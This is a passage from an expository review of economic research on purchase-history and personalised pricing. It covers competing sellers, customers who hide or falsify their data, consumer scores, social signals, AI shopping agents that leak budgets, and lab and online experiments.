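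Each seller knows that the other is willing to accept a market leader, so each has more reason to try to become one by choosing a mainstream first product, closer to the middle of the line. But if both do this, their products are similar from the start and they compete harder on price. Laussel and Resende (2022), in *When Is Product Personalization Profit-Enhancing?*, report that the market still splits evenly in Zhang's equilibrium. Purchase histories therefore still divide customers into two equal groups, even though the sellers have made their products more alike.

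Customers in this model, like those in Fudenberg and Tirole's, look ahead to the offers that will follow each choice. Looking ahead makes them less sensitive to the first price, and Laussel and Resende's comparison implies that more patient customers lead Zhang's sellers to keep their first designs further apart. In both perils, the sellers are the ones who would prefer less informative records, and customers don't hide purchases.

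### Pricing high to find loyal customers

Learning can be profitable if a seller discovers something its rival doesn't. *Dynamic targeted pricing with strategic consumers* (Chen and Zhang, 2009; Zhong Zhang, not Juanjuan Zhang) shows that competing sellers can all gain from purchase-history pricing even when customers are strategic. To recognise its loyal customers, a seller has to charge a price high enough to drive away those who care mainly about price, and this weakens price competition.

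Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe an earlier version with three kinds of customer. Suppose a quarter buy only from seller A, a quarter buy only from seller B, and the other half buy from whichever is cheaper. Nobody will pay more than $10. If A charges slightly more than B in the first period, only its loyal customers buy from it. A then knows who they are, while B can't tell its loyal customers from the bargain hunters.

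In the second period A charges its loyal customers $10, which brings in $2.50 per customer in the market. B can also earn $2.50 by charging $10 and selling only to its loyal customers, so selling to the bargain hunters too is worthwhile only at a price of at least $3.33. A can therefore win the bargain hunters at about $3.33 and earn another $1.67. The seller that sold less in the first period earns more in the second, so neither is eager to undercut the other. In this version, prices are higher on average than without records, even if customers are myopic.

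The result depends on an unusual pattern of tastes. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas note that if both sellers knew every customer's type, they would earn the same as if they knew nothing, whereas in most markets full information would make competition fiercer. In this example, price competition without records is already so intense that profits can't fall much further. Loyal customers also never consider the rival's offer, so poaching can't force down the price they pay. Chen and Zhang also find that targeted pricing can expand the market and raise welfare, because a seller can keep its price to loyal customers unchanged while offering a low price to people who wouldn't otherwise buy.

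### A personal product and a personal price

In Laussel and Resende's model, sellers learn much more about their own customers. After one purchase, a seller knows a customer's exact taste and can make her ideal product at no extra cost. Its rival can offer her only a standard product, so poaching never succeeds.

Suppose again that losses are squared distances and the standard products are at 0 and 1. If B offers its standard product free to A's customers, a customer at 0.3 would still lose 0.49 from the poor match, so A can charge her 0.49 for her ideal product. By pricing this way, each seller earns a second-period profit of 0.292, slightly more than the 0.278 it earns with poaching.

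But each seller now keeps the customers it wins in the first period, so the sellers compete harder for them at the start. If sellers don't discount the future and customers' discount factor is γ, the first-period price is 0.75 − γ. With myopic customers, each seller earns 0.667 over the two periods, compared with 0.778 with poaching.

Patient customers intensify this competition. A customer at 0.2 who chooses A loses only 0.04 from the mismatch now, but will pay 0.64 in the next period. If she chooses B instead, she loses 0.64 now and pays 0.04 later. The more patient she is, the closer the two options are in value to her, and the smaller the price cut needed to sway her. When γ is 0.5, the first price is 0.25 and each seller's total profit falls to 0.417.

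Laussel and Resende compare this outcome with a market in which sellers personalise prices but not products. Personalising products as well raises both sellers' profits if the sellers are patient, customers are impatient and the standard products are fixed far apart. It also raises their profits in an established market where they already have customer bases of similar size, because they no longer have to compete to build them.

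If the sellers also choose their initial designs, they move them towards the middle, as in Zhang's second peril. With myopic customers and sellers that don't discount, the designs move to 0.1 and 0.9, and each seller's profit falls from 0.667 to 0.542. Both sellers might prefer to personalise less, but once they know their customers, each earns more by personalising, whatever the other does.

**When some customers conceal their identity.** Suppose a tiny share of customers avoid being profiled when they first buy, so they can buy only the standard products in the second period. A seller that would have priced its standard product at zero now charges 1, because its few hidden past customers will pay that. The higher price also makes its product less attractive to the rival's customers, so the rival can raise all its personal prices by 1. Second-period profit per seller rises from 0.292 to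 0.792.

The sellers don't keep the increase. Each customer is now worth 1 more to win, so the first price falls by 1. With myopic customers it becomes −0.25, so sellers pay people to join, and total profit is again 0.667. Sellers can keep part of the gain only if they can't charge negative prices. In *Competitive Personalized Pricing*, Chen, Choe and Matsushima (2018) also study customers who can bypass personal prices, and find that competition is intense when no customer can bypass them.

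Now suppose a few customers can instead hide after seeing their personal offer. Each seller then prices its standard product so high that hiding gains them nothing. The seller loses no sales by doing this, because the standard product would not have won over any of the rival's customers. With no cheap alternative left, every returning customer pays her full value for her ideal product. If that value is 2, each seller earns 1 in the second period, but it pays customers 1 each to join in the first and ends up with 0.5. This is less than it earns without hiding if γ is below one third, and more if γ is higher. Laussel and Resende state this comparison the other way round, but their profit formulas give the result here.

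Hiding can also prevent collusion. Without hidden customers, sellers can keep first prices high by threatening to redesign their standard products to appeal to the customers of any seller that cuts prices. In one example, each seller then earns a profit of about 1.5, compared with 0.95 in a market without records. The threat costs nothing to carry out because no one buys the standard products. Laussel and Resende find that the scheme no longer works if a few hidden customers buy them.

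Miettinen and Stenbacka (2015), in *Personalized Pricing Versus History-Based Pricing*, find a similar trade-off between early and later profits in a model where customers face a switching cost and cannot hide. Personal prices raise second-period profits, but first-period competition exactly cancels the gain. Customers lose overall because personal prices lead more of them to leave the brand they prefer and fewer to return to it.

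### Paying for privacy when rivals can buy data

In the models above, sellers learn from their own sales. In *The value of personal information in markets with endogenous privacy*, Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti (2017) consider sellers that instead buy information from a data supplier. Half the customers are new and half are old. No data exist about the new customers, but the supplier knows the exact taste of every old customer who hasn't paid a cost c for privacy.

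Old customers know which sellers have bought the data, but they must decide whether to hide before they see any prices. Each seller charges a regular price to everyone it can't identify. If only A has the data, it charges each identified customer the price that makes her indifferent between the two sellers.

The table below gives the results when A and B are at the ends of the line and losses equal distance. Profits cover both groups, before any payment for data. The last column shows customers' total gain relative to a market without data.

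| Who has the data | A's regular price | B's regular price | Old customers who hide | A's profit | B's profit | Change in customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A, hiding almost free | 1.50 | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.67 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| A, hiding costs 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 18.8% | 1.54 | 0.63 | −0.52 |
| A, hiding impossible | 0.86 | 0.71 | none | 1.10 | 0.51 | +0.26 |
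| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | none | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.50 |

Most old customers stay identified even when hiding is almost free. A customer who likes B's product benefits from being recognised, because A has to offer her a low price to win her. Only customers with the strongest preference for A's product want to hide.

When customers hide, they join those who pay A's regular price, so A raises that price. B can then charge more as well, which lets A raise its personal prices. A higher cost of hiding reverses these effects, so both sellers' profits fall and customers as a group gain. In the same model, though, a monopolist gains from a higher cost of hiding.

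Customers who hide can end up worse off than if hiding were impossible. When hiding costs 0.5, a customer at 0 pays 1.75 in total, but A would charge her 1.71 if nobody could hide.

The timing of the privacy decision matters less here than it does for the single seller of Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman. If customers can see all the prices before paying for privacy, A offers its regular price plus c to those tempted to hide, and nobody hides. These customers pay the same total as before, but A receives the c they would have spent on hiding.

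The supplier prefers to sell to only one seller. If customers cannot hide, it can charge a single buyer 0.59, the difference in profit between having the data and facing a rival that has it. Selling to both would bring in only 0.48. Customers would prefer both sellers to have the data, since the sellers would then compete for each customer individually and nobody would need to pay for privacy. Montes and colleagues conclude that policymakers should worry more about exclusive data deals than about making privacy easy. The abstract of the published version, *The Value of Personal Information in Online Markets with Endogenous Privacy*, states that the preference for a single buyer assumes the supplier sells its data in one block. Montes and colleagues show that the supplier may earn more by splitting the data and selling each seller a different half.

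### Which monopoly results survive competition

As under monopoly, sellers in Fudenberg and Tirole's model lose from purchase records, but because they undercut each other rather than because customers hold back. In Chen and Zhang's model, however, competing sellers gain from records that might not help a monopolist. The finding that easier hiding can hurt customers as a group also largely holds under competition. In Montes and colleagues' model, easier hiding hurts them by raising regular prices, much as it does under monopoly.

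Customers' foresight raises the first price, instead of lowering it, when sellers can poach each other's customers. If personalised products rule out poaching, foresight again lowers the first price and the sellers' profits.

Commitment is also much less valuable when sellers compete. A single seller that can commit to its prices doesn't lose from having purchase records, but Fudenberg and Villas-Boas point out that competing sellers can all lose from having them, even if each can commit to its own prices. One seller's commitment doesn't stop its rival from poaching, so avoiding the loss would require an agreement between them.

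## Misleading signals beyond purchases: profiles, friends and shopping agents

Sellers also set prices using data that customers reveal without buying anything, such as the device they browse on or the friends they talk to. A customer can falsify these data and still buy the product. This can make her look like someone who places a low value on it, whereas hiding a purchase record only makes her anonymous.

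### A costly false signal

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this choice in a one-period model. Each customer's value is either high, H, or low, L, and her behaviour signals to the seller which it is. A high-value customer can send the low signal at a cost c. For example, she might buy the cheaper of two water bottles to look less wealthy. She then goes without the bottle she prefers, and the false signal also hurts the seller, who misses a larger sale.

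The seller looks at the signals with probability t. If it looks, it charges H after a high signal and L after a low one. If it doesn't, it charges everyone the same price. Faking therefore saves a high-value customer H − L, but only if the seller is looking, so she fakes only if

$$t(H-L)>c.$$

The share of high-value customers, μ, doesn't appear in this condition. It determines how many of them fake. After a low signal, the seller can charge L and sell to everyone who sent it, or charge H and sell only to the fakers. If a fraction f of high-value customers fake, the seller prefers to charge L as long as

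$$f\le\frac{(1-\mu)L}{\mu(H-L)}.$$

If L is at least μH, this limit is 1 or more, so all high-value customers can fake and still get the low price. If high-value customers are common enough that μH exceeds L, only some of them fake.

The equilibrium that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe for this second case needs a correction. In their version, the seller always charges L after a low signal, but then every high-value customer would gain by faking. For some to stay honest, the seller must charge H after a low signal often enough to cancel that gain. This correction doesn't change the seller's profit, but it means high-value customers gain nothing, whereas the paper's formulas give them a positive gain.

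In the paper's simulations, half of the customers value the product at $15 and half at $5, and a false signal costs each side $5. The seller's profit per customer is then as follows.

| How often the seller looks | High-value customers who fake | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | none | $7.50 |
| Half the time | none | $8.75 |
| Always | half | $6.25 |

A seller that always looks at the signals collects $7.50 per customer, the same as if it ignored them. Its profit is lower only because a quarter of all customers send false signals, each of which costs the seller $5.

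Looking half the time works better because faking then has a one-half chance of saving $10, which is just enough to cover its cost. The seller has to commit to looking only half the time, because once customers are honest it would rather look every time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a data broker could make the commitment credible by publishing how often each shop requests data.

A reputation can have the same effect. Suppose new customers arrive each round and can see what earlier ones paid. A seller that minimises ordinary regret may still look at customers' signals every time, because for any given set of signals, looking earns at least as much as not looking. Customers notice and start to fake their signals, and the seller's average profit falls towards $6.25. If the seller's algorithm also accounts for how customers would have behaved under a different policy, its average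 profit approaches $8.75. This result requires customers to estimate accurately how often the seller uses their signals, perhaps with the help of an auditor that collects prices from many people.

### Manipulated profiles and the amount of data collected

*Beating the Algorithm*, by Li and Li, models a seller that chooses how many customers to collect data on. It reports that the travel site Orbitz showed higher prices to Mac users, and that browser plug-ins can disguise one device as another. Uber riders have requested and rejected quotes to seem more sensitive to price.

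Customers in this model buy more units when the price is lower. Suppose that at a price p, half of them buy 3 − p units and the other half buy 2 − p, and that production is free. Without data, the seller charges everyone 1.25. If it knows who is who, it charges 1.50 to the first group and 1.00 to the second. A high-value customer can pay a cost c to make her data look like a low-value customer's. If the seller has data on everyone, the outcome depends on that cost:

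| Cost of manipulation | High-value customers who manipulate | Price to those who look low-value | Profit | Customers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1.25 | 1.563 | 0.906 |
| 0.406 | all | 1.25 | 1.563 | 0.703 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1.14 | 1.589 | 0.746 |
| 0.875 or more | none | 1.00 | 1.625 | 0.813 |

Easier manipulation never raises the seller's profit. Nobody holds back from buying in this model, so manipulation only makes the data less accurate.

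Making manipulation easier can also hurt customers. When manipulation costs between 0.406 and 0.875, high-value customers are indifferent between manipulating and staying honest, so a lower cost doesn't benefit them. But more of them manipulate, and the seller responds by raising its price to everyone who looks low-value, so genuine low-value customers pay more.

Li and Li conclude that programmes teaching people to manipulate their data can backfire. In this example, moderate reductions in the cost of manipulating do backfire. Once the cost is below 0.406, all high-value customers already manipulate, so a further reduction only saves them effort. Below about 0.19, customers as a group are better off than if nobody could manipulate.

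**Choosing how much to collect.** Suppose manipulation costs 0.3. If the seller collects data on everyone, all high-value customers manipulate, and its profit is 1.563, the same as with no data. If customers know that the seller can identify only 34 percent of them, the expected saving from manipulation is exactly 0.3, no more than it costs, so nobody manipulates and profit rises to 1.584. The seller therefore earns the most by collecting less data than it could, even if data is free. Li and Li prove this when manipulation is cheap enough to be a threat and high-value customers are not too common.

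If customers can't see how much data the seller collects, the seller has no reason to limit itself, because customers can't respond to extra collection with more manipulation. They therefore expect the seller to collect everything, and they manipulate accordingly. Disclosure raises customers' average gain from 0.756 to 0.874 in this example. Li and Li prove that it never hurts either side, assuming it is truthful, for instance because regulators fine firms that lie. Customers' average gain would be higher still, at 0.906, if the seller collected nothing.

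The seller would not limit its data collection if customers could only hide. With data on everyone else, it could infer that anyone who hid had a high value. Low-value customers have no reason to hide, since being identified already gets them the lowest price.

**Whom to imitate.** When there are many levels of demand, a high-value customer must also choose whom to imitate. If all high-value customers imitated the lowest type, the seller would charge people who looked like that type more than people who looked slightly more eager to buy. In equilibrium, high-value customers therefore imitate a range of low types, and the seller charges everyone who looks like one of those types the same price.

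For example, suppose a customer of type x buys x − p units at price p, types are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the seller has data on everyone, and manipulation costs 0.1. Customers above 1.70 imitate those below 1.48, and both groups pay 0.74. Customers in between pay prices tailored to them, from 0.74 to 0.85. The customers who want the product most therefore pay less per unit than those in the middle, though they also bear the manipulation cost.

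The seller can also disclose its prices instead of its data. In *Price Discrimination With Manipulable Observables*, Tan finds that a seller that keeps its discriminatory prices covert can sort customers only into coarse groups. If it must post the prices openly, every buyer pays a personalised price in equilibrium. Tan adds that this doesn't always reduce buyers' welfare.

### Scores built from past purchases

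Many sellers see only a summary of a customer's history. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, Bonatti and Cisternas (2020) study a customer who buys from a series of firms, each of which sets its price after seeing her current score. The score combines noisy records of how much she bought, with older purchases counting for less.

A strategic customer buys less than she otherwise would to keep her score down. In an example from Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a customer buys less from one firm so that a second firm will see a weaker signal of her demand. If each unit she buys today raises tomorrow's price by 20 cents, and she expects to buy five units tomorrow, each unit today adds a dollar to tomorrow's bill. She therefore behaves as if today's price were a dollar higher.

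The firms lower their prices in response to this weaker demand. Bonatti and Cisternas find that the average price falls below what firms would charge without information about the customer. Customers who are usually willing to pay a lot gain from data collection, because the lower average price outweighs what they lose from price discrimination. In the two-period model, records likewise helped patient customers and hurt the seller.

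Firms prefer a score that gives old purchases more weight than the best statistical estimate would. Today's purchase then has less effect on tomorrow's price, so the customer has less reason to hold back. The pricing algorithms that react slowly to a refusal rely on the same idea.

Bonatti and Cisternas find that the customer becomes less sensitive to price if only the firms can see her score. The same example can show why. Suppose she normally buys one unit less for each extra dollar on the price, and today's price is a dollar higher than she expected. If she can see that her score hasn't changed, she has no reason to expect a higher price tomorrow, so she buys one unit less.

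If she can't see her score, the high price suggests it has gone up. Suppose she now expects tomorrow's price to be 50 cents higher and plans to buy 4.5 units instead of five. Keeping her score low is worth less to her, because each unit she buys today adds only 90 cents to tomorrow's bill. This partly offsets the effect of today's higher price, so she cuts her purchases by 0.9 units instead of one.

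Each firm loses fewer sales when it raises its price, so average prices rise and customers are worse off. Bonatti and Cisternas find that a hidden score can even leave a strategic customer worse off than if she ignored how her choices affect her score.

### What a friend's purchase reveals

A seller can learn about a customer it has never served by looking at her friends. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models two friends who may discuss a new product online before it goes on sale. Each is equally likely to have a high or low value for the product, and they know each other's values. They enjoy the discussion if their values match and dislike it otherwise.

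The seller sees only whether both friends actively take part in the discussion. The friends then arrive to buy one at a time, in random order. If the seller charges the first one H, whether she buys reveals her value. The seller can tell from the discussion whether her friend's value is the same, and so can charge the friend exactly what the product is worth to her.

**The gain from learning.** Over the two sales, a seller without the social data earns H by charging the high price or 2L by charging the low one. If it has the data and the friends don't suspect it, it earns H/2 on average from the first and (H + L)/2 from the second, a total of

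$$H+\frac{L}{2}.$$

This is more than it could earn without the data if L is below two thirds of H. The gain is largest when L is half of H. With values of $10 and $5, for example, revenue rises from $10 to $12.50, which matches the reported maximum gain of 25 percent. In a larger group of connected friends, one purchase can reveal everyone's value, and the maximum gain approaches 50 percent as the group grows.

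If two high-value friends know what the seller is doing, they have a reason to look as if they value the product differently. If either stays quiet, the seller thinks their values differ, and whoever buys second gets the low price.

Suppose that the values are $10 and $5. If both friends take part in the discussion, each gets $10 from it and pays the full $10 for the product. If only one takes part, she gets $2 from the discussion and the quiet one gets $8. A friend who stays quiet while the other talks therefore gives up $2 but has a 50% chance of saving $5 on the product, so she gains 50 cents on average.

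Both friends reason this way, so in equilibrium each stays quiet with 20 percent probability, and each gains only $8.90 on average. They lose more from the spoiled conversation than they gain from the discount, because neither considers how much her silence hurts the other.

Suppose the quiet friend keeps a fraction l of the enjoyment, where l is above one half, and the seller always uses personal pricing. Both high-value friends then lose when the possible saving, H − L, is between 2(1 − l) and 2l times the value of an active discussion. Below that range the saving is too small for them to stay quiet, and above it the discount makes up for the lost conversation.

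**The loss from awareness.** When two high-value friends mislead the seller, it charges the second one L instead of H. With H at $10 and L at $4, the seller earns an average of $12 per pair if the friends suspect nothing. If they are aware and don't value the discussion very highly, two thirds of high-value pairs, or a sixth of all pairs, appear to disagree. Each of these pairs costs the seller $6, so its average revenue falls to $11 per pair. If more pairs did this, the seller would do better to give up personal pricing in some cases, which limits how far the deception can go.

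The loss is one twelfth, or 8.3 percent, which is the maximum that Lin and colleagues report. By their equilibrium formulas, the proportional loss peaks when L is 40 percent of H. Even with this loss, the seller earns $1 more than it would without the data. Both maxima apply to two friends whose values are equally likely to be high or low.

Lin and colleagues conclude that sellers might as well tell customers about the data they collect, because disclosure reduces profit only slightly and secrecy risks a fine. In Li and Li's model, disclosure raises profit. The results differ because Li and Li assume that customers who haven't been told expect the seller to collect everything, while Lin and colleagues assume they don't suspect any collection.

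Knowing how much one more person values the product doesn't always help the seller. If the seller knows that two customers' mutual friend has a low value, it can work out the two customers' values from whether they talk to that friend. But if it knows that the friend has a high value, high-value customers may avoid discussing the product with the friend, and the seller may gain nothing.

### Shopping agents that stay in character

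Software can also act for the customer. *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing* (Dong, Miehling and Langbort, 2020) proposed an early version that works out when a customer under observation should stop browsing and buy. Newer shopping agents use language models to talk to sellers, and they need to know something about the customer to do this well.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much that description reveals about what the buyer would pay. In 720 conversations, one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones and another acted as the sales assistant for a shop with five products priced from about $50 to $400. A third agent read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

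Half of the buying agents received a customer description that gave no dollar amount, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers assigned each of the six descriptions a target value between $50 and $500, which none of the agents saw. The other half of the buying agents received one of those amounts as a maximum budget, with strict instructions to keep it secret. Each version ran 60 times, and all the agents used Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5.

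| Target value | Average estimate from a description | Average estimate from a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

For each extra dollar of target value, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the agent had a description of the customer and by only $0.21 when it had a secret budget. An agent with a description could reveal the customer's value without breaking any instruction, by asking the questions that such a customer would ask. The student's agent raised concerns about a $40 difference in price, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $400.

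Alavi and Nozari ran two checks to see whether the estimates depended on obvious clues. When they removed all financial language from the descriptions, the slope fell to 0.85. In the second check, they kept the original descriptions but deleted mentions of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the finished conversations, and the slope was 0.93. Some direct clues survived this editing, such as one agent's request for something "reasonably priced", so the second check doesn't completely separate how the agent shopped from what it said about money.

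The slope of 1.00 also doesn't show that a seller could estimate a real person's value so accurately, because the target values were the researchers' judgements of what such customers would pay. Three descriptions written for the same $300 target produced average estimates of $386, $290 and $480. The result is better evidence that the agent reading the conversation could tell the kinds of customer apart. This remains untested between different language models, and the sales agent never used the estimates to raise a price.

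Alavi and Nozari argue that privacy instructions can't stop this leak, because the agent reveals the customer's value by doing its job well. But they didn't test an agent given both a description and an instruction to shop without revealing anything. Deleting clues from a finished conversation doesn't test this, because the agent had already chosen its questions.

They propose three defences:

- An intermediary could turn the customer's description into a generic request before the seller's agent sees it.
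- The buying agent could present a different profile in each session.
- A service could combine many customers' requests so that a seller can't link a conversation to one person.

Each would make the agent's service less personal or less consistent. A customer could also describe herself as poorer than she is, but her agent might then look for the wrong headphones, a drawback much like that of choosing the cheaper water bottle.

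### Buying software that learns too obligingly

Even without a description, an agent can reveal a customer's value through the way it learns from prices. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) reverses the roles of buyer and seller from research on pricing algorithms. The buyer commits to learning software, and the seller, who may know how the software works, can adapt prices to its behavior.

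Okumura's example is an advertiser that uses EXP3, a standard algorithm that shifts gradually towards whichever action has paid off best. Suppose the advertiser's value for an advertising space is equally likely to be $10 or $6. The seller can find out which in two steps:

1. It charges $8 for a while. If the value is $10, buying earns the advertiser $2 each time, so the software buys more and more often. If the value is $6, buying loses $2, and the software learns to stop.
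2. It then charges slightly less than the value it has inferred. Buying is still just worthwhile, so the software learns to buy almost every time.

In a long relationship, the first step is a negligible share of the rounds, and the advertiser's average gain falls almost to zero. A patient strategic customer with a value of $10 would have refused the price of $8, but the software behaves like a myopic customer.

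Okumura proves that the same weakness affects every algorithm whose ordinary regret per round shrinks to zero against any sequence of prices. Such an algorithm must respond almost optimally to any price the seller keeps in place for long enough. If that price lies between two possible values for the buyer, the best response depends on which value is the true one, so the algorithm's behaviour reveals it. Low regret gives no protection because regret doesn't account for the lower prices the buyer might have faced by behaving differently.

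The buyer's value here is private and fixed, unlike in earlier research where some of these algorithms seemed safe from manipulation. That research assumed either that the other side already knew the buyer's payoffs or that the buyer's private information changed every round.

Other common methods fail too. Software that tries every action a set number of times and then sticks with the best one doesn't have to reveal its value during the trial, but the seller can offer good terms until the software commits and worse ones afterwards.

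Okumura's solution adds a test and a threat to leave. In the simpler version, the software first tries every action equally often, whatever the buyer's value, so the seller learns nothing from this phase. The software records how often each action wins the product and what it costs. It then keeps using the action with the highest average payoff and checks the results against the earlier record. If either the winning rate or the average payment changes by more than chance can explain, the software stops buying forever.

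This threat gives the seller a reason to keep its terms steady. The seller has to set them in the first phase, before it knows anything about the buyer's value, and changing them later would end the relationship. Like free hiding in Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman's model, the software in effect commits the seller to prices that don't depend on the customer's history.

The simple version has a long first phase, in which it would try each action about 24,000 times over a million rounds. A second version tries each action only 1,000 times, then gradually eliminates the worse ones while checking each action's results against the early record. When the seller's policy is stable, this version learns about as fast as any algorithm can.

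In the long run, both versions guarantee the buyer at least what she would gain if the seller knew only how likely each value was and set the most profitable fixed terms. With values of $10 and $6, the seller's best single price is $6, so a high-value buyer gains $4 per round instead of almost nothing. If the lower value were $4, the best single price would be $10, and her guaranteed gain would be zero.

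The guarantee also assumes that the software will carry out its threat to leave. A buyer who could override the software would often want to return, since worse terms may still be better than no product. Okumura's model includes only sellers with a stable policy and sellers that adapt strategically to the buyer. In a real market, the software could mistake a general rise in prices for an attempt to exploit the buyer, and wrongly leave the seller.

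## Do people hide? Experiments and field evidence

The models so far assume that customers, or the software acting for them, work out how a seller will use what it learns. Whether real people do so is a matter of evidence. For a single seller that can't commit to later prices, the theory makes four predictions that an outsider could in principle check:

- Some customers refuse prices below their value.
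- Some pay for anonymity, as long as it costs no more than the discount it brings.
- A seller that keeps records charges less at first.
- More buyers hide as hiding gets cheaper, which can raise the seller's profit.

Ordinary sales data can't show whether the first prediction is right, because a customer who holds back looks like one who doesn't want the product. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling participants what the product is worth to them. Low introductory prices are ambiguous evidence too. Netflix and Amazon Prime have offered new customers free trial months, but these also let people find out whether they like the service.

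### Falsifying answers to a pricing survey

In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024) tested whether people try to game a pricing model they know about. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and sold them a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5.

In the first stage, 804 people received a fixed fee for answering two surveys and stating the prices at which they would buy the ticket. One survey asked ten risk-related questions on subjects such as investments, insurance and smoking. The other asked for ratings of ten film genres. These people had no reason to lie, and the researchers used their answers to build a pricing model for each survey.

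Under both models, each person's price was £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09, depending on how much they seemed willing to pay. The middle price was the best single price for the first group. The models explained only 14 and 11 percent of the variation in what people would pay, and would have raised revenue by just 1 to 2 percent.

In the second stage, 302 new participants took the risk survey and 301 took the film survey, knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set their price. After answering, but before seeing any price, they could pay 10p to hide their answers and get the anonymous price of £1.85.

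People who took the risk survey falsified their answers to look more cautious. For example, they were more likely to say they would sell an investment after a sharp fall. Their answers differed significantly from the first group's on seven of the ten questions, and the model's estimate of what they would pay fell by about 8p on average. In the film survey, only two answers differed, and the estimate did not fall.

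Some of these differences may have arisen because the second group knew that a lottery was coming. Bó and colleagues therefore ran both surveys again, each with about 150 people who knew about the lottery but were told that its price was fixed. Their answers differed from those of the main experiment's participants on four of the risk questions and none of the film questions. This is good evidence of deliberate falsification in the risk survey, though it is narrower than the first comparison suggests.

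Participants also lied by claiming to expect faster income growth, which could have led the model to predict that they would pay more. This did them no harm only because the final model did not use their answers to that question.

**Paying to hide.** In the risk survey, 31 percent of participants paid for anonymity, compared with 23 percent in the film survey. The researchers had expected more people to pay in the film survey, because people who don't know how to falsify their answers have more reason to hide them.

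The average personal price was about £1.93 in the risk survey and £2.01 in the film survey, while a hidden buyer paid £1.95 including the fee. For someone who bought the ticket, hiding therefore cost an average of 2p in the risk survey and saved 6p in the film survey, yet more people hid in the risk survey. Of those who didn't hide in the film survey, 76 percent were due to face the top price, so hiding would have saved each of them 14p if they bought.

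On average, participants guessed that the highest price was £2.58 in the risk survey and £2.76 in the film survey, both well above the real figure, so they didn't underestimate how far prices could vary. Bó and colleagues think people most likely saw no connection between films and lottery tickets and so assumed their ratings wouldn't affect the price. Another possibility is that they were overconfident in their ability to fool the model.

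A third possible explanation is that people paid to keep their answers private for reasons unrelated to price. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants in the later sessions rated the sensitivity of the risk questions at 3.5 and that of the film questions at 1.6. If people paid because the questions were sensitive, even 31 percent is too high an estimate of how many hid strategically.

If the ticket is worth its average payout of £2.50, participants' surplus averaged 35p in the risk survey and 23p in the film survey. Surplus was lower in the film survey because participants paid more and because the share who bought was 10 percentage points lower. The seller's revenue did not differ significantly between the surveys. Bó and colleagues caution that the payoffs depend heavily on how accurate their pricing model was.

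The prices in this experiment depended on personal characteristics, not on earlier purchases. Each person had only one chance to buy, so nobody could gain by refusing a price below their value. In the theory, the anonymous price rises as more people hide, but here it stayed at £1.85, so the experiment tests customers' decisions but not the seller's response. Because the fee was always 10p, the experiment also doesn't show whether more people hide when hiding is cheaper.

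Bó and colleagues recommend telling customers more about how pricing algorithms use their data, but an experiment they describe, by Jeanne Hagenbach and Aurélien Salas, gives some reason to doubt that this would help. Participants answered six questions about themselves and could then hide some of the answers to stop an algorithm from guessing another. They chose badly which answers to hide, and explaining how the algorithm worked made their choices worse.

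### Consent to the tracking of past purchases

A laboratory experiment in Berlin is closer to the models because its sellers set prices using purchase records. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination under Endogenous Privacy* (Heiny, Li and Tolksdorf, 2020) starts from Fudenberg and Tirole's model of two competing sellers and lets each buyer choose, at no cost, whether to allow tracking of her first purchase.

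A buyer's best choice depends on who sees the record. If both sellers see it, a buyer who consents receives a discount offer from the seller she didn't choose, so everyone should consent. If only the seller she chose sees it, that seller can use it to charge her more, so everyone should hide. In that case, buyers would pay less as a group if they all consented, but each can do better by hiding, much like the prisoner's dilemma that arises under monopoly when hiding is free.

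The researchers recruited 160 students; 96 played buyers and 64 played sellers over 20 rounds. In each market, six buyers stood at different points on a line between two sellers. The product was worth 15 to every buyer, minus 1 for each step to the seller, and sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 10. Participants earned about €20 on average. The table compares the model's predictions with the results.

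| | Both sellers see the record: predicted | Observed | Only the chosen seller sees it: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 8 | 5.68 | 6 | 5.48 |
| Later price to a seller's own identified customers | 4 | 4.12 | 6 | 3.97 |
| Later price to anonymous customers | 6 | 4.19 | 6 | 4.02 |
| Later price to a rival's identified customers | 2 | 3.28 | 6 | 4.02 |
| Buyers who consent | 100% | 67% | 0% | 65% |
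| Inefficient switching | 33% | 23% | 0% | 16% |

About two thirds of buyers allowed tracking in each case, although the theory predicts opposite choices. The abstract says that buyers were more likely to consent when only one seller received the record. The overall figures don't show this, and the detailed results support it only in the first ten rounds, for buyers with few privacy concerns.

Experience did move buyers in the predicted direction. When only the chosen seller saw the record, the odds that a buyer consented fell by more than half between the first ten rounds and the last ten. Consent did not change significantly when both sellers saw it. Buyers who worried more about online privacy also consented less, but only when a single seller saw the record. Since consent averaged 65 percent over the 20 rounds, many buyers must still have been consenting at the end.

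Those buyers may have chosen sensibly. When only the chosen seller saw the record, sellers charged identified customers 3.97 on average and anonymous ones 4.02, so being recognised did not raise the average price. Under the model's formulas, sellers should have charged identified customers about 4.5 and everyone else 3, given that 65 percent of buyers consented.

So the ratchet effect that should have driven buyers to hide barely appeared. Heiny and colleagues suggest that sellers may not have realised that returning customers tend to prefer their product, or may have been unwilling to punish people for sharing information. Either way, the fall in consent is harder to interpret, because buyers became more cautious about a price increase that sellers mostly didn't impose.

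When both sellers could see the purchase records, each offered the other's identified customers a price of 3.28, nearly a point below what it charged anonymous buyers. First prices were predicted to differ between the two cases, but the observed gap of 0.2 was not statistically significant.

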